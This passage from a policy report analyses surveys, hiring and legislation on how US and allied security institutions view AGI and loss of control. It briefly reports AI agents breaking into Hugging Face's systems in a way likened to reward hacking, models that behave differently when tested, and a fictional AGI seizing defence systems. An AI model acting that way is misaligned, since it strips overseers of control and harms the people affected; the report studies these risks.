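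Some respondents evidently struggled with this format. Seventeen gave years in an impossible order, such as a 10% year later than their 50% year, and two more gave them exactly backwards. The analysts reordered the two reversed forecasts and kept only the middle year from the other 17. This was sensible, but the errors suggest that the other probabilities in the survey may also be rough.

The median forecast for ASI was 2038, and the median gap between a respondent's AGI and ASI forecasts was five years. Twenty respondents said the transition from AGI to ASI would never happen. According to the report, 81% expected it within ten years of AGI. That percentage probably excludes the 20, because otherwise almost no respondents would have expected a slower transition.

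Tkeshelashvili and colleagues point out that these dates are close to those of professional forecasters. However, one of the two forecasts they cite is for "weakly general" AI, which sounds much easier to build than a system at human level in every domain. One respondent wrote that AGI and ASI were not useful concepts for policy, and others accused companies of manipulating the definitions to attract investment.

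### What "outside human control" covers

The answers clustered at both ends, with a quarter of respondents giving 15% or less and another quarter giving 75% or more. The median of 33% therefore does not show a consensus that the chance is about one in three, and few respondents may have held that view.

It is also unclear what respondents were estimating. The report describes the question as the probability that AI "operates outside human control", while the press release adds "with no way to regain it". If respondents saw the longer wording, they were estimating something near the worst end of Apollo Research's scale. Under the shorter wording, an agent that escaped from a test for a few days might count, in which case the event had already happened before the survey closed, because OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 July.

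IST also wrote incorrectly in the press release that 33% of respondents expected AI to escape control within ten years. The 33% is the median probability that respondents gave for this event. Mauro records that the lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, went further at the launch and said respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control, although the median respondent thought it less likely than not. DiMolfetta's (2026) headline, *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*, was closer to the data, but 10% is a low threshold for such a loosely defined event.

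Some 87% of respondents put the chance of AI being outside human control within ten years at 10% or more. Only 26% put the chance of a catastrophe causing 10 million deaths by 2050 that high, although that question covered about 14 more years. If roughly the same people answered both questions, around six in ten saw a substantial chance of losing control of AI but not of mass death. They were presumably picturing failures that people could survive and perhaps reverse.

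### How 61% can find the risk too high

IST modelled the project on a problem the physicist Arthur Compton faced in 1942, when he had to estimate the odds that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere and decide whether to go ahead. IST therefore asked respondents how likely an AI catastrophe was and how much risk was worth taking for American leadership in AI.

Only about one in four gave a double-digit chance of catastrophe by 2050, yet 61% of those who answered both questions put the risk at or above their own limit. These results are compatible because a person can think a disaster very unlikely and still find the risk unacceptable. Here are eight invented respondents:

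| Respondents | Estimated chance of catastrophe | Highest acceptable chance | Estimate compared with limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% to 20% | 1% to 5% | Above |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | Below 1% | Above |
| 1 | Below 1% | Below 1% | Same range |
| 2 | Below 1% | 1% to 5% | Below |
| 1 | 10% to 20% | Over 20% | Below |

Two of the eight (25%) give a double-digit chance of catastrophe, while five (63%) put the risk at or above the limit they would tolerate. The three people in the second row account for most of that gap. A 2% chance of 10 million deaths is 200,000 deaths on average, so it's not strange that they reject it. The person in the last row thinks catastrophe is fairly likely but counts as satisfied because their tolerance is even higher.

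The 61% figure comes from only 56 of the 111 respondents, those who gave concrete answers to both questions. Of these, 25 (45%) put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 9 (16%) in the same range and 22 (39%) in a lower one. The 34 who were at or above their limit make up 31% of everyone who took the survey, yet the press release opens with "a majority of national security experts". People who were willing to name an acceptable risk may also differ from those who were not, perhaps because they have thought about the subject for longer.

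The nine people in the same range could be on either side of their limit. The report's main text describes the limit as the maximum risk that society should accept, which would make a risk within that range tolerable. One chart caption instead describes it as the level at which pursuing AI leadership becomes unacceptable, which would make the same risk intolerable. The share who rejected the present risk is therefore either 45% or 61%, depending on how respondents understood the question. The report's own figures contradict an appendix heading that claims most experts place the risk "above" their threshold.

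The question behind the 61% figure was about a catastrophe that AI causes, which is broader than loss of control. Someone who feared terrorists with an AI-designed virus could reasonably have counted that. Tkeshelashvili linked the result to humans losing control when she presented it at the launch, but that link is not in the published description.

### Are these odds unusually high?

Respondents most often put the chance of catastrophe between 1% and just under 5%, and a majority put the chance of human extinction from AI within 50 years below 1%. For comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of AI experts from 19 May to 10 June 2026, in the middle of IST's survey period. The median expert gave a 1% chance that by 2050 AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period if AI progress was slow, and a 5% chance if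 it was rapid.

A tenth of humanity is roughly 800 million people, about 80 times IST's threshold of 10 million deaths. The same experts would presumably have given higher odds for the lower threshold, so IST's respondents don't look more alarmed than AI specialists and may be less so.

Looser definitions of catastrophe produce much higher estimates of risk. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI, and Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that the experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes within five years. But the study counted any financial loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe.

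### Misuse ranked above loss of control

When respondents ranked the three greatest threats from AI to US national security, 72% included misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation followed at 51%. Cybersecurity flaws in AI systems and people gradually ceding agency to AI tied at 39%.

Ceding agency is the gradual disempowerment that the Canadian background paper described. Concern about it was common, but much less common than fear of human enemies. This ranking resembles the priorities in the American threat assessment and McCallum's speeches, though the respondents gave disinformation far more weight than the 2026 assessment did.

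Respondents could choose only three threats, so the 61% who did not choose ceding agency may still have considered it a danger. A person might rank misuse first because it is already happening and still regard loss of control as worse in the long run. The options also differed in breadth, since misuse covered both biological and cyber weapons. Everyone saw the options in the same order, which may have led more people to choose those near the top, though the 21-point gap between misuse and disinformation is probably too large for this to explain.

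Loss of control was a more prominent concern in the questions about warfare. The greatest military concern, which 62% placed in their top three, was that AI would speed up decisions beyond what human commanders can manage. Officers could lose control of a battle in this way even if every system worked as designed. Some 96% said that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons, and 89% opposed letting AI autonomously control the systems that command nuclear forces. Among the 42 people who answered the optional nuclear section, the most feared scenario was accidental war after a false warning.

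Respondents were also worried about rivalry with China. More than half (54%) said AI would raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China, while 7% said it would lower it. Yet most did not favour an unrestricted race. A majority (61%) supported arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and only 10% said the United States should prioritise systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which are the systems the leading companies most want to build.

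On the balance between speed and safety, 32% of the 111 respondents leaned towards safety, 29% leaned towards speed, and 38% chose a balanced approach. Philip Reiner, IST's chief executive, and Jack Shanahan, a retired air force general, wrote in the foreword that the respondents' preferred balance was "already tilted toward caution", but the gap between the safety and speed groups was only three or four people.

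### Are the institutions ready?

When asked about gaps in defending against AI threats, 59% of respondents named speed of response, 48% legal and regulatory frameworks, and 38% coordination between government and companies. In written answers, respondents complained that the national security community underestimates how quickly AI is improving. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Others said that senior officials lacked technical knowledge and that the government had no way to test AI models independently. Cybersecurity Dive pointed out that officials who therefore depend on companies for expertise may let those companies shape the rules.

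Respondents also saw no procedure for acting on a warning sign that people were losing control of AI. They were evenly divided on whether there would be a reliable sign before AGI arrived, with 39% confident and 39% sceptical. Of the 42 people who answered the cybersecurity section, 28% were somewhat confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that went beyond its limits, and 26% were not confident or thought it might be impossible. Almost nobody who answered the nuclear section thought the government was prepared to manage AI in nuclear systems.

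The survey's wording encouraged some of this pessimism. The main written question asked for the most significant gap in the community's understanding of AI, which assumes that there is one and left officials no obvious place to say the agencies were doing well. The researchers also used language models to find themes in the written answers before people checked them, and phrases such as "near-universal agreement" describe these themes without giving a count. The gaps respondents chose are more informative than the finding that gaps exist, and they mostly chose slow institutions over missing technology.

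These complaints also limit what the survey can show about the agencies' own views. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which funded the survey, said in the press release that it demonstrated how concerned the national security community was. But many respondents described their colleagues as not concerned enough. If they were right, the survey reached worried specialists inside institutions that do not share their worry. One respondent, however, thought that leaders had focused too much on risk and were holding back innovation.

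### Selection and timing

Appendix C of the report says that the sample is not representative and probably contains too many people who consider AI an important policy issue and share IST's interests. All the respondents were based in the United States. The report also warns that people may have given more socially acceptable answers in interviews, but there were only 16 interviews, so this can't have changed the results much.

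Self-selection could have changed the survey's results a great deal. About 29 of the 111 respondents gave a chance of catastrophe of 10% or more. If none of the 239 invited people who did not complete the survey would have given such an answer, the share among everyone invited would be 8%. If all of them would have, it would be 77%. The survey cannot narrow this range. Reiner and Shanahan wrote that the sample size was meant to keep the group from being overly biased in either direction. A larger sample reduces chance error, but it does not reduce bias if the extra people come from the same networks.

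The US government is also large enough that a hundred current and former officials could worry about loss of control even if its agencies dismissed it entirely, and IST would be likely to know them. The survey therefore does little to show whether agencies take the risk seriously. It is much better evidence that some experienced people who could raise the issue in government meetings are concerned about AI.

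The survey closed on 15 July, the day before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, so respondents could not have known about the attack, and their concern about control was not a reaction to it. A reader could think it was, because the report discusses the July incidents alongside the results. Tkeshelashvili said in the press release that the incidents "all happened after the survey closed", which is true only of their disclosure.

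Respondents did know about other recent AI news. The survey began soon after Anthropic revealed its Claude Mythos model, and several wrote that their AGI timelines had shortened in the past few months. People who answered in May also knew less about the latest models than people who answered in July, and the published results combine their answers.

### The funder's position

FLI is not neutral about advanced AI. In October 2025 it published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025) announced the partnership behind the survey that same month and listed catastrophic loss of control among its subjects. Chaudhry later spoke at the launch event.

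Funding of this kind is more likely to influence which questions a survey asks than how people answer them. A defence contractor might have paid for a survey about the dangers of falling behind China, and the same 111 people could have given answers that supported an equally alarming headline. The choice to compare each person's estimate of the likelihood of catastrophe with their personal limit also gave FLI its most quotable result.

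IST did, however, publish several findings that do not suit FLI especially well. Misuse ranked above loss of control as a concern, most respondents put the probability of catastrophe below 10%, and only 12% wanted to strongly prioritise safety over speed. IST's policy is that funders do not determine its conclusions, and the report is more careful than the publicity for it. At the launch, Chaudhry called for better cyber defences for small operators such as water utilities, talks with China, and more use of the US executive's existing powers, but he did not ask for a ban.

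### The Council on Foreign Relations survey

In 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked foreign policy experts who would control frontier AI and who would govern it. Brandt and Segal summarise the experts' expectations for 2035 in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*. According to CFR's *How experts think AI will change the global balance of power*, the respondents came from around the world and answered by placing sliders between 0 and 100. They had backgrounds in security studies, law and civil society as well as AI, so the group was broader than IST's, but the survey is less direct evidence about security officials.

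CFR's respondents were also pessimistic about institutions. More than 80% expected AI governance to be fragmented, and only 5% thought domestic bodies such as regulators and courts would keep pace with the technology. They thought a deal between the United States and China was the most likely route to a binding agreement. IST's respondents rated international coordination the least effective of the measures against catastrophic risk, even though most supported arms control.

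More than 70% of CFR's respondents said a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change. This is a prediction about politics, and someone could make it while thinking such an accident unlikely. It therefore can't be compared with IST's 33% as an estimate of loss of control.

Experts in the CFR survey also split into two camps, with 46% expecting frontier AI to stay in the hands of a few actors and 54% expecting it to spread to dozens of states and other groups. Few chose anything in between. Brandt and Segal suggest that one camp expects progress to keep requiring enormous computing power, while the other expects breakthroughs that make powerful models cheap. This kind of disagreement about the technology might also explain why IST's respondents clustered at both ends of the range when they estimated the chance of losing control.

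The two groups had similar worries about the power of AI companies. Almost 70% of CFR's experts expected these companies to be the most powerful non-state actors by 2035, and the group named regulatory capture by AI companies as one of its top concerns. IST's respondents said the government already relies on the companies to explain what their products can do. CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order* lists a different funder, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, so FLI's influence cannot explain the agreement. But the two surveys are not fully independent, because both think tanks recruit from American foreign and security policy circles, where people read the same reports, attend the same meetings and may well have answered both surveys.

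## Hiring by agencies and officers' participation in expert forums

The people who answered IST's survey spoke only for themselves. A job advert is more official, because an agency has approved it and expects to pay someone to do the work it describes. But most government jobs with "artificial intelligence" in the title have little to do with AGI. The agency may want a tool, such as software to translate intercepted messages, or it may be worried about misuse and need people to stop AI-assisted hackers. Only posts for assessing what the best models can do and how fast they are improving help show how seriously an agency takes AGI.

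### Nine American job adverts

Two keyword web searches in December 2026 found the nine adverts in the table, all from US agencies. ODNI placed five, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency in the Department of Commerce, placed four. The searches did not cover the recruitment pages of GCHQ, MI5 or Canada's signals intelligence agency, so the sample provides no evidence about hiring there. It also leaves out posts not advertised on the open web, such as any on the classified jobs site that ODNI runs for its own staff.

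| Purpose | Post | Employer | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using AI | Director of the Mission AI campaign | ODNI | Lead work to advance AI in the intelligence community |
| Using AI | Systems integrator for the same campaign | ODNI | Make its components and suppliers work together |
| Using AI | Senior adviser on AI and advanced computing | ODNI | Put frontier models to use in intelligence work |
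| Defending AI systems | Agent security researcher | NIST | Test AI security and advise agencies on safe deployment |
| Assessing AI | Technical staff, Frontier Assessment | NIST | Test American and foreign models and track progress |
| Assessing AI | Cyber specialist | NIST | Evaluate how well models can hack |
| Assessing AI | Biology specialist | NIST | Run national security tests on biological models |
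| Assessing AI | Technical director for AI | ODNI | Follow rivals' development of AI |
| Assessing technology in general | Deputy national intelligence officer | ODNI | Cover emerging and disruptive technologies |

ODNI's plans for using AI are ambitious. Its *Director Mission AI Campaign* (2026) lists a salary of up to $209,700 a year, and ODNI described the campaign to would-be integrators as a "no-fail mission". ODNI's *Senior Advisor Artificial Intelligence & Advanced Compute* (2026) advertises a permanent post, although the campaigns last only 18 to 36 months. ODNI wants the adviser to "operationalize frontier AI systems for mission use". An official could want all this without believing that AGI is realistic. But the adviser also has to brief leaders on the risks of deploying AI, so some thinking about loss of control may happen in a job meant to speed up adoption.

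None of the nine posts is for defending ordinary networks against attackers who use AI. The closest is the agent security job listed on USAJOBS (2026), the federal recruitment site, which involves securing AI systems themselves. The job is in NIST's AI testing unit, CAISSI, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, the agent security team studies risks including the hijacking of AI agents and reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. OpenAI's agents were attempting something similar to reward hacking when they broke into Hugging Face. This security job is therefore more closely related to loss of control than most of the assessment jobs are.

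The post that comes closest to being about AGI is NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026), which was open for three weeks in February. NIST wanted someone to test models, follow indicators of AI progress and brief officials. Whoever took the job would be among the first in government to notice AI approaching human level, although the advert mentions neither AGI nor loss of control. NIST's other two assessment posts concern misuse. One is for a cyber specialist to relate models' hacking abilities to the tactics of real adversaries, and the other is for a biologist to evaluate frontier biological models. The NIST unit that is hiring works closely with the national security agencies but is not one of them, so its hiring is only indirect evidence of the agencies' views.

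The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) advertised a temporary post in *Technical Director for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It told applicants to focus on "adversary development and adoption of AI" and to improve the agencies' collection of intelligence about it. Risk and governance appear once in the advert, at the end of a list of subjects to keep up with. The threat assessment had the same emphasis on rivals.

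Canada's signals intelligence agency, the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), has published an AI strategy that gives some idea of what it wants its staff to do. The strategy commits CSE to using AI, promoting responsible and secure AI, and countering malicious use by others. It defines AI safety as making sure that systems work as their developers envisioned without unintended harm. But apart from adversaries' use of AI, the dangers it lists are mundane, such as staff trusting inaccurate output. It also describes language models as not designed to be capable of reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with agents having got into another company's servers on their own. CSE expects to have trouble hiring and keeping data scientists, so assigning some of them to AGI would be a credible sign that it took the subject seriously.

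On 30 September 2026, ten weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, NIST listed all six of the American testing unit's teams as "not hiring at this time". The unit may have filled its posts or run out of money. NIST had updated the page the day after the executive order on "Super Intelligence", perhaps only to change the terminology, so the hiring notices could be older than that update. In February, NIST had used a special hiring procedure for occupations with a "severe shortage of candidates", which suggests it had wanted more people than it could easily find.

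### Movement between agencies, institutes and companies

Adam Beaumont, GCHQ's chief AI officer, became interim director of the UK's AI Security Institute in autumn 2025. According to his official biography, *Interim Director*, his work at GCHQ included overseeing efforts to understand AI threats, improve security and speed up the responsible adoption of AI.

Commentators mostly asked what his arrival meant for the institute. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, which broke the news, predicted closer ties with the intelligence agencies. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, saw a move towards security and defence and away from safety. But the institute continued to study whether people can control AI. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that its researchers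 were studying whether models recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour. This matters for loss of control because developers cannot rely on tests if a model behaves well only during them.

The appointment is weaker evidence about GCHQ. The agency lost its most senior AI specialist for about a year, and it would probably have resisted this if it had thought the institute's work pointless. But Beaumont may just have wanted the job. His return is more informative. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported in August that he was going back to a previous position at GCHQ and that Henry de Zoete, a government adviser and technology entrepreneur, would replace him. GCHQ now has a senior official who has spent months among people testing frontier models and can tell colleagues what those people worry about.

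Agencies have for some time been able to learn from the testers less expensively by sitting on advisory boards and taskforces, which takes some staff time. BusinessCloud reported that GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, had joined the advisory board of the institute's forerunner alongside Yoshua Bengio. In the United States, MeriTalk's *NIST AISI Establishes New Taskforce* described a group formed in November 2024 to test advanced models for dangers to national security, with members from the National Security Agency and the Pentagon's AI office. The group's subjects included nuclear, biological and cyber security, so its members could have joined out of concern about misuse alone.

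People also move from companies into government. Jade Leung led governance work at OpenAI before she became the institute's chief technology officer, and in August 2025 she also became the prime minister's AI adviser (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). Such appointments suggest that governments know they lack expertise. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Annual Report 2025* gives an example from an exercise with leaders of AI companies and former senior officials. The industry participants kept expecting the officials to use powerful AI tools decisively, and the officials replied that industry was supposed to have the experts. Someone who has worked on both sides can help with this, but may also bring a company's assumptions about AI into government.

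Moves from agencies to companies are the hardest to interpret. In June 2024, Paul Nakasone, who had led the National Security Agency until earlier that year, joined OpenAI's board. OpenAI gained a director who had experience protecting secrets and whom officials trusted. Nakasone may have thought AI was becoming important to national security, but he had already left the NSA, so his choice did not commit the agency to anything.

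### What military writers have published about AGI

*Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article by Zweibelson in a Marine Corps University Press journal, includes a scenario for 2030. An American AGI achieves nearly a century of scientific progress and makes most citizens rich. It then asks the country's leaders for access to all defence systems, saying that only it can stop a Chinese AGI, and takes total control of them. Rivalry leads to loss of control in this scenario, because the leaders hand over power out of fear of China. Like the scenarios from Ottawa, the story illustrates a danger without estimating how likely it is.

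Other military writing treats AGI as an opportunity. In an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the writer advises building up production of drones and ground robots now, so that the armed forces can quickly take advantage of "sudden AGI-driven design leaps". The writer evidently thinks AGI is plausible enough to plan for, but recommends preparing by building more autonomous weapons.

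In January 2025, *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the Chinese armed forces, printed a full-page article about AGI by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defense University. Hu, who has held the rank of major general, was the chief designer of the Chinese military's first large computer wargaming system. Rong and Hu expected AGI to change war far more than earlier technologies had. They feared that states would use immature AGI weapons and that striking first would become the best defence. They also asked whether people could supervise an AGI that surpassed them, but left the question open.

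The newspaper's editors check articles against military and party positions, so this one had more official approval than an essay in an American journal normally gets, though it appeared in a section for debate. Over the next year or so, Chinese military writing on AI turned to practical matters such as procurement and the use of DeepSeek's models, with no visible follow-up to the article. The article shows that senior Chinese military academics could raise loss of control in public 18 months before the Ministry of State Security could cite an American accident, but not that their commanders agreed with them.

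### AI safety forums and meetings with industry

There is less evidence of officers taking part in the forums where people worried about AI usually talk. The Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to do the most good they can, has an interview by Rodriguez with Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who is now vice president of a think tank. The interview, recorded in October 2025, is about a future in which war becomes too fast for people to stop. This resembles the greatest military concern in IST's survey, and it could happen without AGI.

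In his talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness* at an AI safety event, Mark Beall said that no army could defeat a superintelligence that had escaped human control, and that there were already "whispers in war colleges and military journals" about preventive war. The second remark is hearsay about officers' views, and Beall had a reason to take such talk seriously because he wanted the whole country to mobilise.

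Members of LessWrong, a site with long-running discussions of AI risk, have talked about soldiers more than they have talked with them. In *Would it be good or bad for the US military to get involved*, one contributor guessed that more engagement by national security officials would help and suggested technical papers for them to read. Others worried about infighting and secrecy inside the armed forces. The thread is evidence of what the AI safety community wants from the military, not of the military's own interest.

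Serving officers are easier to find at meetings about their own jobs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Bridging the Policy, Military, and Technology Fields* lists the US Air Force's deputy chief of staff for nuclear matters and the colonel in charge of its nuclear command and control division among the participants in a workshop. Plexal's *Director GCHQ joins LASR roundtable on resilience and commercial potential of AI* (2025) reports that GCHQ's director joined a round table on AI security at a large industry conference that year.

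The US Army went further and organised its own exercise. On 27 April 2026 it brought 14 executives from firms including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft to the Pentagon, according to the Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*. In the scenario, an adversary in the Indo-Pacific used AI to attack Army networks faster than human defenders could respond. The Army wanted to find existing AI tools it could try out within 30 to 90 days. Three months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, generals and an OpenAI executive discussed AI-driven cyberattacks on the assumption that a hostile state would be behind them.

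IST also held a meeting about its survey. In *IST Convenes Industry, Government, and Researchers on AI and National Security Survey*, an October 2026 article, Verman and Karlen (2026), who work for IST, wrote that experts from industry, government and research had examined the results and discussed what to do next. They also presented the participants' main takeaways. The participants were responding to findings that IST had already published, so any agreement among them should not count as a second, independent survey.

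### From one officer to an agency

Officers who write about AGI generally do so in a personal capacity. American officials with security clearances usually have to submit writing about their work for review before they publish it. Reviewers look for secrets, so their approval does not mean the agency shares the opinions expressed. The analysts who have read classified assessments of AI are the least free to discuss them, so public articles come disproportionately from people who may not know what their own service has concluded.

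Anonymity removes some of these constraints. However, *85% экспертов по нацбезопасности требуют надзора за ИИ до развёртывания моделей* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, notes that IST publishes its survey data only in aggregate, so outsiders cannot tell which agency a worried respondent works for.

Self-selection is the larger problem, as it was in IST's survey. Mauro quotes Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute as saying that national security officials had been "very difficult to reach" in the past. The few who attend forums are therefore probably not typical of their colleagues.

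A single article is weak evidence of how an agency's leaders view AGI, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an agency has 10,000 employees, of whom 100 think about AGI a great deal if the leaders dismiss it and 300 do if the leaders take it seriously. Each of them has a 5% chance of publishing an article about AGI in a given year, so on average they would publish 5 articles in the first case and 15 in the second. The chance of at least one article is over 99% in both cases. An observer who started with a 20% estimate that the leaders take AGI seriously would therefore raise it to only 20.1% after finding one. Counting all the articles would be much more informative, but outsiders rarely know how many people could have written one.

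### The people who draft the assessments

Individual views can still matter, because individuals write the judgements that an agency later publishes as its own. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that decision-makers' beliefs about AI matter as much as what the models can do, since people who misjudge the technology may rely on it too much in one area and dismiss it in another. The same is true of the analysts who advise them.

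The ninth post in the table shows how few people may be involved in deciding what the threat assessment covers. ODNI's *Deputy National Intelligence Officer for Emerging & Disruptive Technologies* (2026) advertised a job on the National Intelligence Council, which prepared the 2026 assessment. The job was open to the public for about two weeks, and whoever got it may help decide whether AGI appears in a future edition.

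Even if an analyst writes a paragraph on superintelligence, colleagues in other agencies who find the subject speculative could remove it or reduce it to a phrase such as "AI autonomy". Hiring and forum participation are therefore better guides to which subjects analysts may raise inside an agency than to what the agency will conclude about them.

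## The Pentagon's committee on artificial general intelligence

In December 2025, Congress ordered the secretary of defense to form a committee of the Pentagon's most senior officials by 1 April 2026. The committee's subjects include AI systems that "approach or achieve" AGI. The order is in section 1535 of the fiscal year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets policy for the US armed forces and authorises their spending.

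### From Senator Rounds's bill to Section 1535

Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, proposed an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" on 31 July 2025 in a separate bill, *S. 2604* (U.S. Senate, 2025). The Senate's draft of the defence act included the committee under the same name, according to Akin Gump's *House/Senate Defense Committees Advance AI Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bills*. The final text, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (U.S. Congress, 2025), renamed it the "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee".

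Both texts give the committee the same members. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are co-chairs. The other named members are the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau, four under secretaries, and the chief digital and AI officer. The secretary of defense can add representatives of other offices. Both texts also require a report to Congress by 31 January 2027, with a public unclassified part and an optional classified annex, and end the committee on 31 December 2027. They differ on most other points.

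| | S. 2604 | Section 1535 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | AGI | "Advanced" AI capabilities |
| Policy | No such task | Write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing systems more advanced than any that exist, including any that approach or achieve AGI, and for reducing their risks |
| Technology | Analyse the current path of technologies that "would support" AGI | Analyse the forecast path of technologies that "could enable" AGI |
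| Adversaries | Assess their path "towards the goal" of AGI | Assess how their use of AI might develop, including "any pursuit" of AGI |
| Military effects | Analyse the uses and implications of AGI | Analyse how advanced or general-purpose AI in military networks might affect commanders |
| Strategy | Adopt AGI, with ethical and policy guardrails | Adopt and oversee advanced or general-purpose AI in a "risk-informed" way, and assess whether people can override it |
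| Resources | Include new kinds of funding, such as loan guarantees | Estimate money, staff and infrastructure |
| Threats | Counter adversaries' use of AGI | Counter adversaries' use of advanced AI, including AGI |
| Meetings | No minimum | At least once every three months |
| Definition of AGI | AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence "across most cognitive tasks" | None |

The missing definition gives the department a good deal of freedom, because the committee could make AGI look near or remote by choosing a definition. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* had to use IBM's, which requires AI to match people at "any task". A system that matched people at most tasks but was very poor at a few would count as AGI by Rounds's standard but not by IBM's.

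Despite its new name for the committee and vaguer wording, the final law is better evidence of concern about loss of control than the bill was. Rounds treated AGI mainly as something for the armed forces to acquire before an enemy did. His bill mentioned guardrails but did not address whether people could overrule the system. Section 1535 does, and it adds "risk mitigation" and oversight to the committee's work. The wording is still cautious, since the guardrails have to preserve appropriate human decision-making only "to the extent practical". The law also leaves unclear whether Congress had in mind a commander overriding a targeting program or the much larger problem of recovering an AI system that has escaped.

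It isn't clear who wanted the changes. *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, by ARI, an advocacy group that says it helped shape the proposals in both chambers, reports that the final section combines the Senate's text with Section 235 of the House bill. So the new wording may have come from the House rather than from anyone who objected to Rounds's version.

### No public sign that the committee exists

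As of 30 June 2026, no public material showed whether the department had formed the committee or held a meeting, according to *The NDAA*, a commentary by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) for the Institute for Law & AI. Brief web searches in December 2026 found no later announcement, so it is not publicly known whether the department met the deadline.

The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), published six days after the deadline, also does not indicate whether the secretary had done what Section 1535 requires. It describes the requirements but does not mention AGI.

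On 14 May, Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, testified to a House subcommittee. The law gives him a seat on the committee, but his *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) mentioned neither the committee nor AGI. It covered his office's projects, mainly the Maven Smart System, which helps commanders find and choose targets.

This silence is weak evidence that the committee does not exist, because the law does not require the department to announce forming one, and the department has become less open about its AI staff in general. After President Trump's order on terminology, it renamed Stanley's office the Super Intelligence Office, although the office still works on ordinary military AI. In *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, Vincent (2026) reported in November that the office's website now named only Stanley and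 his deputy, and that spokespeople would not confirm who ran Maven, the department's best-known AI program.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an observer was 80% sure in April that the department would obey the law by forming the committee, and thinks 70% of such committees would leave no public trace by December. A committee that doesn't exist would certainly leave no trace, so finding none multiplies the odds that it exists by 0.7, from 4 to 1 down to 2.8 to 1. The observer should still be about 74% sure that the committee exists.

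If the committee does exist, it may not have done much. Basumallik and colleagues calculate that it might meet only three or four times before its report is due. Congress gave it no staff or budget, so its members have to borrow both from their own offices. They are also among the busiest people in the Pentagon, and might send subordinates who would write a report that satisfies Congress and leaves the hard disagreements for later. But Basumallik and colleagues point out that similar committees have sometimes worked, helping the department act on software modernisation and autonomous systems.

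Congress was stricter elsewhere in the same act. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires a team under the chief digital and AI officer to write a standard method for assessing AI models by June 2027, and the department to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. The secretary must brief Congress within 30 days of each milestone, starting with the creation of the team. If Section 1535 had the same briefing requirement, legislators would at least know whether the AGI committee existed.

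However, Section 1533 would probably not cover an early AGI, because it exempts systems that have fewer than 500 users a year or are still in research and testing. The department would presumably test its first AGI with a few users.

### Congress's attention and the department's

Section 1535 shows that some members of Congress, though not necessarily most, think AGI deserves study. The act contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI, by Basumallik and colleagues' count, and these were a small part of a huge bill that Congress passes every year. Many members who voted for it had probably never heard of the committee. The section also contains no assessment of when AGI might arrive or how dangerous it would be, and it provided no money, so passing it required little commitment from Congress.

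The law is even weaker evidence of what the Pentagon thinks about AGI, because the Pentagon has to obey it regardless of its leaders' views. Outsiders could learn more from choices that the law leaves open, such as whether the deputy secretary attends in person, assigns full-time staff or calls extra meetings.

At least one senator has tried to keep the department interested. On 3 March 2026, Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, wrote to the secretary, Pete Hegseth, to suggest six subjects for the committee and ask for a staff briefing within 60 days (*Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). He wanted to know how far China's best models lag behind American ones, what Chinese leaders think about AGI and superintelligence, and whether the United States could detect a secret Chinese data centre. He also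 asked whether AI could become so good at AI research that its abilities would grow very quickly, and whether this could give one country a lasting lead.

That last question is close to what worries many AI safety researchers, who fear that people might lose control of AI that improves itself. But Banks asked only who would win, and none of his six subjects is the risk that the United States might lose control of its own systems.

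### AGI in the fiscal 2027 defence bill

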